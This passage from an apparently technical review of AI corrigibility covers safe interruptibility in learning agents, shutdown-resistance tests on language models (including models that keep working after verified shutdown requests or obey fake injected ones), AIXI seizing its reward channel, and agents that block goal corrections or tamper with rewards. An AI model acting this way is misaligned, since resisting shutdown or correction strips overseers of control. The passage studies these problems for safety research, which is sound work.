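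They prove that the same holds for a group of joint-action learners, which observe what every other agent does and keep a separate value for each combination of actions. If one car brakes because its passenger took over, the car behind records the braking and learns what it leads to, without needing to know why the other car braked. But the tables of values become enormous, because ten agents with four actions each have over a million combinations in every state.

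Independent learners keep values only for their own actions, and El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that they fail to ignore interruptions even with a neutral rule. Their counterexample has two agents, a and b, that each choose 0 or 1 and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. An operator keeps trying to force a to choose 0 and b to choose 1. Suppose b's estimates also favour 1. When a chooses 0, it gets a reward only if b explores, picks 0 and is not overridden. The probability of this is (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is b's exploration rate and θ is the probability that the operator overrides b. The value a learns for choosing 0 therefore depends on how reliably the operator overrides b.

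The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them is overridden and have them all discard that step. Orseau and Armstrong warned against deleting interrupted episodes, and deletion can mislead an agent. If the designers threw out every step that ended in a certain state, the agent would conclude that it can't reach that state. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem because, in their model, an override depends on the situation before the agents act, not on what happens afterwards. The remaining steps are therefore a fair sample of how the world responds. But frequent interruptions leave little data, and larger groups of agents must discard more steps.

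Their theorems also assume that the agents store their learned values in tables. The researchers suspect that a neural network would fit too closely to the states that interruptions keep pushing the agents into, and suggest training it more on periods when nobody has interrupted for a long time.

### Policy gradients

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues class ordinary policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, and A2C's behaviour supports this.

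The reason is visible in REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. For each action taken, it changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

G · ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the sum of the rewards that followed, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. G is a record of what happened, including everything that happened during overrides. If the operator keeps stopping the warehouse robot outdoors, low totals follow the decision to go outside, and training makes that decision rarer. Later overrides thus enter through G, much as they enter Sarsa's target through a′. A2C compares G with a learned estimate of how good the state is, but that estimate comes from the same interrupted experience.

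Overriding the present action adds a second distortion, because the formula assumes that the policy chose a. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small experiment with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, and a modification that favours actions the policy is unlikely to choose. Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa all chose the first action every time and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned a policy that favoured the worst action, so that the modification would usually replace it with the best one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest score. It neither ignored nor exploited the modification, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

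So no theorem here guarantees that a policy-gradient learner will ignore interruptions, and there is good reason to expect that it won't if they reduce its reward. REINFORCE might be repairable along the lines of Safe Sarsa, by replacing the part of G that follows an override with an estimate of what the base policy would have earned, but the estimate would have to be accurate in the situations where the agent seldom gets to act freely.

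This matters for language models because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods late in training. If overseers cut off some of a model's attempts at a task, and those attempts scored badly as a result, training would favour any behaviour that made a cut-off less likely. If nobody interrupted the model, training can't have taught it anything about interruptions directly, though it might still have taught it to finish tasks whatever gets in the way.

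A language model, unlike a robot with a Q-table, can also read that a shutdown is coming and respond to it without having experienced one before. Its behaviour can resemble planning even if its training was model-free, so even a training method that ignored every override would not determine how the model responds to an announced shutdown.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and a shutdown warning. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown even at the expense of the task, and in 2 per cent when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

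*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, points out that most models in the experiment resisted shutdown more often when the command to allow it was moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. This was unexpected because developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more authority.

According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the experimenters favour the explanation that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put completing tasks first. This would fit how policy gradients work, but the experimenters didn't vary the training, so they couldn't test it.

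*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in the same set-up and concludes that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. Thorstad describes a further variation in which the prompt explained that the model would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. This also eliminated the resistance, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to preserve itself.

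Thorstad gives other reasons for caution. The task involved no significant harm, the evidence comes from a single task in a single study, and after the models received clearer instructions, the problem lay mostly with one of the thirteen. He thinks the results for the other twelve might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for the runs with a clear instruction, but less convincing for the original runs, because the three models that resisted were also the most capable.

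The newer *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covers far more situations. It took records of AI agents and developers working on software, cut them off at some point, inserted a shutdown request and recorded how a model responded. The models could check a digital signature on the request to distinguish a genuine order from the operator from text inserted by somebody else. The main experiment ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 50 tasks or sessions from each of three datasets, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption.

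The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (bug-fixing tasks), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any dataset, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

Failure rates were mostly much higher in a smaller set of tests without the signature check. On Terminal-Bench 2, the rate rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen, from 3.9 to 29.1 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and from zero to 23.0 for Fable 5, but fell slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 77 per cent of these failures, the model continued the task without refusing the request or asking for a delay.

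Some of this resistance may be sensible caution. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A corrigible agent accepts shutdown from authorised people, so a model that accepts it from anyone isn't corrigible either. A low rate of resistance is therefore a good sign only if the model also ignores fake requests.

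Caution doesn't explain all the failures, though. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model's signature check had shown that the request was genuine.

### What the behaviour leaves open

Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the failures by the reason the tested model gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, the tested model described the request as suspicious in 39 per cent of failures and put the task first in 22 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, it mentioned that the work was nearly finished in 14 per cent and gave no reason in 52 per cent. The failure rate was lowest on all three datasets when the model was told that somebody had cancelled the task. This fits the idea that models keep going because they have a job to finish, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

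But the reason a model states is also model output, and Biyani and colleagues say that their labels do not establish the model's motivation. A model could fail to stop in the same way because training rewarded a habit of completing tasks, because it misread which instruction takes priority, because it doubted who sent the request, or because it calculated that shutdown would defeat its goal. These causes would need different remedies. Clearer instructions should correct a misreading, and signatures should remove doubt about the sender, but neither would do much if the model had calculated that it should stay on.

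Even perfect compliance would not show why the models complied. ShutdownMod tests only what a model does after the request arrives, so a model that talked its operator out of making the request would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals supplied in the prompt, not goals a model may have acquired in training. The models may also have noticed that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average probability was 0.95 or higher for transcripts from the two benchmarks and 0.79 for those from real conversations.

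In the gridworlds, Leike and colleagues could change only Rainbow's update rule and see the behaviour change. The shutdown studies on language models, by contrast, vary the prompt and compare finished models whose training differed in many ways. To find out whether policy-gradient training itself makes models resist shutdown, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same tasks, interrupt some copies in ways that reduce their reward, and then give all the copies the same shutdown requests.

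## Can model-based planners, up to AIXI, be safely interrupted?

Unlike a model-free learner, a planner can foresee an override and look for a way round it. But some planners take no account of overrides, so they don't resist them. Whether a simple planner takes account of overrides depends on which actions it records.

### What a finite planner records

Take a planner that learns a model of a finite MDP by counting how often each action in each state leads to each next state. From these counts it estimates the transition probabilities P̂(s′ | s, a), and then it solves

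Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. This is the Bellman optimality equation with an estimated model. Overrides don't appear in it, as Langlois and Everitt showed, so they can affect the planner only by distorting what it learns about transitions and rewards.

Langlois and Everitt proved convergence for Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa, so extending their result to a planner with a learned model is an inference. It needs little extra argument if the planner records the executed actions. Given the state and the executed action, the next state doesn't depend on who chose the action, so overrides don't bias the planner's transition counts. If the planner also tries every action in every state infinitely often, and increasingly picks the highest-valued ones, it should converge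 to the optimal policy and so be safely interruptible.

Recording intended actions should have the opposite effect. As with Q-learning, the override then looks like part of the world, so the planner should learn to account for it. The planner could also combine what it has learned about separate steps into a plan it has never tried.

Suppose the warehouse robot has tried to carry a box on 100 steps outdoors, and the operator made it stand still on 80 of them. A log of executed actions shows 20 attempts at carrying, all successful. A log of intended actions shows 100 attempts, of which 80 mysteriously failed. Suppose too that the robot can disable its remote control in one unpaid step, and has learned that carrying always works afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and the same rewards as before, its plans have these values:

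| Plan | Log of executed actions | Log of intended actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes indoors | 6 | 6 |
| Go outside and carry | 9 | 1.8 |
| Disable the remote, then go outside and carry | 8.1 | 8.1 |

With executed actions in the log, disabling the remote is a waste of a step. With intended actions, it is the best plan.

Recording executed actions can still mislead the planner if the operator knows something that the robot's state leaves out. For example, if the operator stops the robot only when it rains, and the robot has no rain sensor, every carry in the log comes from a dry day. The robot would overestimate the value of carrying.

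A planner that already has a correct model doesn't face these problems, because the optimal policy is safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong note that designers could also let an agent finish learning before adding the interruption mechanism. The problems arise when the agent has to keep learning while people interrupt it.

### What AIXI maximises

AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, instead of a table of states. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write its beliefs as a weighted mixture ξ of environments ν:

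ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The right-hand side adds up the probability that each environment gives to the percepts, if the agent takes those actions. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν, so an environment that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI is then the policy

π = arg max V_ξ(π, h),

where V_ξ(π, h) is the expected discounted reward after history h if the agent follows π and the percepts come from ξ.

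The double bar in the first formula separates percepts, which AIXI predicts, from actions, which it treats as free choices. AIXI has no model of itself to explain where its actions come from. If its history contains executed actions, it cannot represent that someone else chose some of them, so it should plan as though it will choose all its future actions. If its history contains intended actions, programs that include the operator's overrides will predict its percepts better, and it should plan around those overrides. This too is an inference from the formulas, by analogy with the finite planner.

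### Why AIXI fails the definition

The definition of safe interruptibility covers every pattern of interruptions, including no interruptions at all. In that case, it requires only that the agent be asymptotically optimal. AIXI is not, so it fails the definition even if it is never interrupted.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. His proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior in that class.

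Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get by constructing a "dogmatic" prior around any computable policy π. They can do this because the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the programming language in which K measures program length. The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter ε sets how strong the dogma is. With ε = 0.1, AIXI gives this environment a weight of about 0.91, so deviating has an expected value of at most 0.09. AIXI follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.1. It never finds out that the punishment isn't real, because the hypotheses with and without the punishment make the same predictions until it deviates.

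For example, suppose AIXI is rewarded for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With this prior, AIXI would settle for an average reward of 1/3, although random guessing would earn 1/2. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as the upper limit of the Legg–Hutter intelligence score, which is expected reward averaged over all computable environments. But the score also depends on a prior, and Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a different prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

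These results show that AIXI can fail to learn enough, not that it resists its operators. If π is a computable policy that leaves the off switch alone, the matching dogmatic prior makes AIXI leave it alone too, as long as it expects enough reward. Another prior could make AIXI disable the switch at the first opportunity. To use a dogmatic prior as a safety method, designers would first have to write the safe policy as a program, which is the problem they wanted AIXI to solve.

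More exploration can make up for the lack of learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Lattimore and Hutter expect AIXI to become weakly asymptotically optimal if designers add enough exploration. Orseau and Armstrong call the original AIXI "not a good candidate" for safe interruptibility and instead work with an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed to explore forever.

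### A universal agent that can be interrupted

The Lattimore–Hutter agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments. It finds the first one on the list that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that environment. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts have to keep growing because in some environments a better reward comes only after a long run of unpromising actions, so an agent that explored one step at a time would miss it.

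Overrides can break up these bursts. If the operator tries to interrupt at every step and each attempt succeeds with probability θ, a test that needs τ actions in a row runs uninterrupted with probability (1 − θ)^τ. Orseau and Armstrong found that, with the original exploration rate, θ would have to grow as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t). After a million steps, attempts to interrupt would still fail 38 per cent of the time.

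They therefore made two changes. The first is to start bursts more often, with probability √(t + 1) − √t, which is roughly 1/(2√t). That gives about 1,000 bursts in the first million steps instead of about 14, and allows the schedule

θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1),

which closely matches one of the schedules for Q-learning and cuts that 38 per cent to about 7. The second change stops the agent from switching models between bursts. This only simplifies the proof, and Orseau and Armstrong expect that the theorem would hold without it.

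Their Theorem 18 states that, with this schedule, the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments. The proof starts from the fact that an override can't make the agent reject the true environment, because the history contains the executed actions and the true environment always predicts their results correctly. The agent moves down its list only when a model fails, so after finitely many steps it settles on a model that never fails. That model may still be wrong about actions the agent hasn't tried.

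The proof then splits the agent's average shortfall into two parts and shows that both tend to zero:

- **The agent doesn't always follow its final model's best policy.** It departs from that policy only during random bursts, and those affect a shrinking share of steps.
- **The final model's best policy might be worse than the true best policy.** Suppose it fell short by more than some fixed amount on a lasting share of steps. At each of those steps, some sequence of τ actions would prove the model wrong. The chance that the agent starts a burst, picks that sequence at random and meets no override is at least about (1/√t) · (1/log t)^τ · m^(−τ), up to a constant, where m is the number of possible actions. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent is certain to run the test eventually and reject the model. But this contradicts the assumption that the model never fails again.

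Orseau and Armstrong present the agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. Their example shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself make an agent avoid having its actions overridden. But this agent ignores overrides because it plans as if it will always choose its own actions, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that predicts overrides.

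The guarantee also holds only under narrow conditions. In a world with real randomness, such as endless coin flips, no deterministic program on the list is right, and the agent would keep discarding models forever. The guarantee is only of weak optimality, and it depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Lattimore and Hutter proved their result for a constant discount factor γ, and they show that no weakly optimal policy exists for a discount function that makes an agent more far-sighted as it ages.

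No computer can run the agent, since no algorithm can find the first environment that fits the history. No computable deterministic policy could replace it either. Lattimore and Hutter prove this using an environment that computes what the policy would do and gives a reward of 1 only for doing something else. They argue that nature is rarely so adversarial, and that an agent with access to real random numbers might avoid the problem.

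Even with unlimited computing power, the agent could take extremely long to learn. With two possible actions and an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, it would need more than 10⁴⁰ steps before one could expect a single successful ten-step test. Occasional interruptions would slow learning far less, but exploring in random bursts of growing length is dangerous.

### Shutdown as death

Theorem 18 covers temporary overrides, but after a permanent shutdown AIXI receives no more percepts. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, and proves that a reward-maximising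 agent treats death exactly like a state that it can never leave and in which the reward is always zero.

Whether the agent avoids or seeks death then depends on the numbers the designers choose for its rewards. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and γ is 0.9. Staying on is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so it avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying on is worth −5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers death, even though adding or subtracting a constant normally changes no decisions. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain, immediate death if rewards are non-negative and seek it if they are negative.

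"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests using negative rewards as a tripwire. A capable agent with negative rewards would find a way to destroy itself before it improved itself into a superintelligence, and nobody would have to define in advance what counts as too capable. The paper acknowledges that a suicidal agent is also dangerous. Such an agent also violates the 2015 requirement that an agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Adding a constant to every reward would not make the agent indifferent to shutdown either, unless the value of continuing happened to be the same in every situation.

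AIXI also becomes too confident that it will survive, because it can learn from surviving a risk but not from dying. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of permanent shutdown at every step. After AIXI has survived 500 steps, the weight it gives the true environment has fallen by a factor of about 150 relative to the weight it gives an otherwise identical environment without the risk. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the course of action it takes. It may still believe that actions it has never tried, such as walking off a cliff, would kill it.

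This suggests that an AIXI that had repeatedly survived a risk of shutdown would see less and less reason to make sacrifices to guard against it. That gives operators little reassurance, because the argument doesn't cover kinds of shutdown that AIXI has never risked. The same loss of caution would also make AIXI careless about real dangers.

All of this depends on treating missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. They propose treating missing probability as ignorance about what happens next, and valuing each policy as if that probability went to the worst possible outcome. If rewards are non-negative and can be zero, the worst outcome is zero reward forever, so each policy has the same value as under the death interpretation. But if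 rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst outcome is −1 forever, and the agent no longer has a reason to seek an end to its percepts.

The choice of interpretation can also make an agent more reckless. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but the risky action has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With steep discounting, if the missing probability means termination, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the risky choice is worth 4/3. So the same agent would switch from avoiding termination to risking it. How AIXI treats shutdown depends on modelling choices that designers might not realise they are making.

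### Why AIXI might seize its reward

AIXI's pursuit of reward gives a stronger reason to expect it to resist its operators than any concern about death does. People give AIXI rewards to make it do a task, but AIXI maximises the rewards themselves. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) argue that an agent able to take over the world could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. To protect that reward, it would also have to neutralise anyone who might interfere. An operator with an off switch could interfere by shutting the agent down.

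A later paper on the same work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), states that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power for this reason. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that the problem would arise whatever form of reward people chose to give. Wyeth and Hutter cite this argument as a reason to study versions of AIXI that pursue a goal other than reward, and they extend AIXI's definition to a wide class of utility functions.

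The argument about seizing reward requires AIXI to learn that it can control its reward, which a badly chosen prior might prevent. The lack of exploration behind AIXI's formal failure may also keep it from discovering how to take control, while an AIXI that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal is more likely to discover this. Theorem 18 is also of limited value, because the agent would satisfy the definition even if the optimal policy were to seize the reward channel.

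The argument applies to agents that plan to maximise future reward, but not necessarily to every system trained with rewards. Q-learning, for example, does not maximise reward when something modifies its actions.

### BoMAI and the sealed room

Cohen and his co-authors designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) to have no use for power even if it knew how to get it. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

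BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Influence outside the room therefore can't increase the reward it maximises, and in principle this holds even for an omniscient BoMAI.

To learn safely, BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode over to a human mentor, who chooses its actions. The probability of a handover is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, capped at 1. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do much better, because it can draw every possible conclusion from its observations.

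BoMAI's design removes most of the incentive to resist correction. Between episodes, operators can switch it off or start rewarding something else without affecting anything it optimizes for. Within an episode, BoMAI may lose some reward if the operator leaves early, so it still has an incentive to keep the conversation interesting. This incentive follows from the set-up, but it is a much smaller problem than an agent that has an incentive to control the world.

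BoMAI's safety also depends on its world-model predicting no further reward for the episode after the door opens. At first, BoMAI might consider a false model in which events outside still affect its reward. The proof that it is unambitious therefore concerns the long run and rests on an assumption about its models. For the earlier period, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness* offers only informal arguments. BoMAI is as impractical as AIXI, since it has to simulate the whole world under many models.

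### Deferring to a mentor

An agent that acts in the open world can't rely on a sealed room. Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed that such an agent should be pessimistic about unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor for help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler version with stronger guarantees.

The agent is a form of AIXI whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. Suppose L is 100 and a familiar plan is worth 0.9. A new plan would give the maximum reward of 1 forever, except for a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If the worst possible reward were 0, the new plan would be worth 0.98 and the agent would choose it. With a worst case of −100, the new plan is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the agent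 keeps to the familiar one.

If even the best available plan has a value of −1 or less, a mentor (a human or a trusted AI system) takes over until the agent's confidence recovers. Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for stretches that slowly grow longer. This lets the agent learn from them without exploring on its own. With γ = 0.99, the published schedule has mentors in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps and about 4 per cent after a trillion, even if the agent never loses confidence.

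Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost all steps. They also prove that if a short program can recognise an event, the agent's own planning won't cause it before a mentor has. For example, if a short program could detect that someone had disabled the off switch, and no mentor ever disabled it, the agent wouldn't either.

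This is closer to what operators want than Theorem 18, because it covers the agent's conduct from the start and applies to things the designers never thought to forbid. But it stops protecting against an event once a mentor has caused that event, for example by disabling the switch during maintenance. It also doesn't cover events that take a long program to recognise, which may include subtle manipulation of an operator.

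The mentors' takeovers resemble interruptions, and the agent has no incentive to avoid them because it plans as if it will choose every action itself, much like the finite planner that records executed actions. But the design does not guarantee that an operator can take over when the agent is confident, because only the agent's own estimate of value and a random draw trigger takeovers.

### From AIXI to language models

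AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit with a core team of Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar, wants to apply this kind of theory to current AI systems. It looks for methods general enough to describe powerful agents and precise enough to support safety proofs, and plans to adapt the best ones to agents built on language models. Golden Handcuffs and the work on AIXI's utility functions are recent examples of the theory, but neither tests a language model.

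It is unclear how closely such models resemble AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train frontier systems mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning is still important. When that reinforcement learning uses short, separate tasks, it is closer to BoMAI's episodes than to AIXI's lifelong pursuit of reward. A language-model version of Golden Handcuffs would also need a substitute for the universal prior, which makes the agent give weight to possible disasters in unfamiliar situations. A model that was confident in such situations wouldn't call the mentor when it most needed help.

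## How does an agent's model of itself change its response to modification?

AIXI and the other planners described so far assume that they will choose all their future actions using the goal they have now. But a real agent runs on a computer that people can modify, and a capable agent might learn to modify it too. Whether the agent resists a modification, seeks it or ignores it depends on the goal it uses to judge the future and the policy it expects to follow then.

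### Actions that rewrite the agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents whose actions have two parts. The first part affects the world, and the second selects the agent's policy for the next step or, in another version of the model, its utility function. An agent that doesn't want to change selects its present policy or utility function again.

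The model is a deliberate exaggeration in which the agent can modify itself in any way at any time. A design that doesn't modify itself under these conditions shouldn't do so when it has fewer opportunities either. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. Q-learning, for example, keeps changing its table of values, but the rule that maps its whole history to an action stays fixed.

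The utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on the history so far, and the agent adds up the discounted scores. Write h for the present history, h′ for the history one step later, and V(h′; π) for the value of following policy π from there. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they value an action a at step t:

- **Hedonistic:** Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ · V(h′; π) ]. The agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then.
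- **Ignorant:** Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ · Vₜ(h′; π) ]. The agent scores every step with its current utility function, and assumes that it will keep following the policy π that it is now evaluating.
- **Realistic:** Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ · Vₜ(h′; πₜ₊₁) ]. The agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts the future with πₜ₊₁, the policy that its action installs.

In one example, a general-purpose agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and earns reward for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug: typing a certain command instead of a move changes its utility function to one that always gives the top score of 1.

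To compare the three agents, suppose that γ is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and a player that doesn't care about the result earns 0.1. Suppose also that the agent can make a good move and rewrite its goal in the same step, as the formal model allows.

| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Policy expected in the future | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of rewriting it |
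|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent counts a score of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well after the rewrite, so the rewrite makes no difference. The realistic agent foresees that its successor won't care which moves it makes, so it expects 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 per step afterwards, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5.

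### What the three theorems establish

Rewriting the utility function to a constant 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent after any history (Theorem 14). No step can score more than 1, so no policy can beat one that scores 1 at every step. Correctly predicting how the rewrite will change its behaviour doesn't prevent this, because the agent still evaluates the change with its new utility function rather than its current one.

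What such an agent does next is less certain. In the worst case, its only goal is to stay switched on and keep receiving perfect scores, which would make it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which would happen.

By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one step. This holds if its beliefs, utility function and available policies don't depend on past modifications. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid self-modification. It could damage its own circuitry while doing something else, for the same reason that Q-learning drinks the whisky in the gridworld experiment.

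Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent's first policy maximises the realistic value, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. A successor that would act worse after some possible observation lowers the value of the action that installs it, so the agent picks a different action. The same argument applies to the successor's choice of successor, and so on.

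The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. It might also install a successor that would act badly in situations that never arise. The theorem covers only the utility function, not its inputs, so a realistic chess agent wouldn't rewrite its goal but might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had already shown that an optimal agent need not modify itself. Hibbard assumed that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy when there is a tie. An ignorant agent with that tie-breaking rule wouldn't modify itself either. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard also assumed that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, which excludes an operator who edits it.

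### Protecting the goal, mistakes included

The realistic agent would refuse a repair by the same calculation that makes it refuse the chess bug. If the designers wanted to update the chess agent to let beginners win, it would score the resulting future by its current goal and, like any planner facing a change of goal, could gain by blocking the update. Its calculation treats correction and sabotage alike because both lower its score.

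Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to fix a badly specified goal. They infer this rather than prove it, since their theorems cover only changes that the agent makes itself. The inference follows from the same calculation whenever the agent can influence whether the change happens.

They also warn that a realistic agent may remove useful parts of its own design. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. If its designers make it explore at random, it may delete the exploration, because exploring usually lowers its expected score. That would undermine safe interruptibility, because the guarantees for Q-learning and for the Lattimore–Hutter agent depend on exploration that never ends.

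An agent that considers how modification would change its behaviour protects itself from accidents, but it also resists its designers' corrections. If the agent ignores this effect, it accepts correction but may damage itself or let somebody else damage it.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes the trade-off between agents that are aware of their own corruption and agents that are not. An aware agent guards its reward function against hackers and takes care when it upgrades itself. An unaware agent is indifferent to its designers correcting its reward function, but it has no incentive to improve itself because it ignores how better software or hardware would improve its future decisions.

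The unaware agent still doesn't meet all the criteria for corrigibility on the 2015 list. If it builds helper agents to pursue its goal, a later correction to its own reward function may leave theirs unchanged, and they would keep pursuing the old goal. The unaware agent has no reason to build helpers that would be corrected along with it.

Everitt and Hutter also point out that an unaware agent won't resist being made aware, but an aware agent will resist the reverse change. This suggests that designers who are unsure of their reward function should start with an unaware agent and make it aware only once they trust the function. If they start with an aware agent and then find a mistake, they may not be able to make it unaware.

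An agent that knows it can be modified will protect its reward function only if it uses that function to evaluate its plans. If it instead maximises the reward signal it receives, it will protect its aim of getting a high signal, but may replace the reward function that produces that signal.

### Rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply the distinction to reinforcement learning with a reward function that can change while the agent acts. Their remedy for tampering is to have the agent predict what will happen at each step and score the prediction with its current reward function. This idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code once they have proved that the rewrite is useful.

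If the reward function changes, such an agent changes its mind about what to do. It might push rocks into a goal area for a while and then clear them out again. There are two ways to plan when this can happen:

- **Agents that consider the change** work backwards. They begin with the last step and work out what they would do there under each reward function they might then have. They do the same for the step before, and so on back to the present. They judge all the resulting futures by their current function. These are the realistic agents of the 2016 paper.
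- **Agents that ignore the change** look for the policy that would do best by the current reward function if they followed it to the end. They take its first action. At the next step they repeat the search with whatever reward function they have by then. They don't need to predict their future reward functions at all.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a small gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. A user stands on a tile next to the agent's starting point and corrects the two values if the agent steps on that tile. Two other tiles each store one of the values, and the agent can flip a value between +1 and −1 by stepping on its tile.

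| Agent | What it maximises | What it does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
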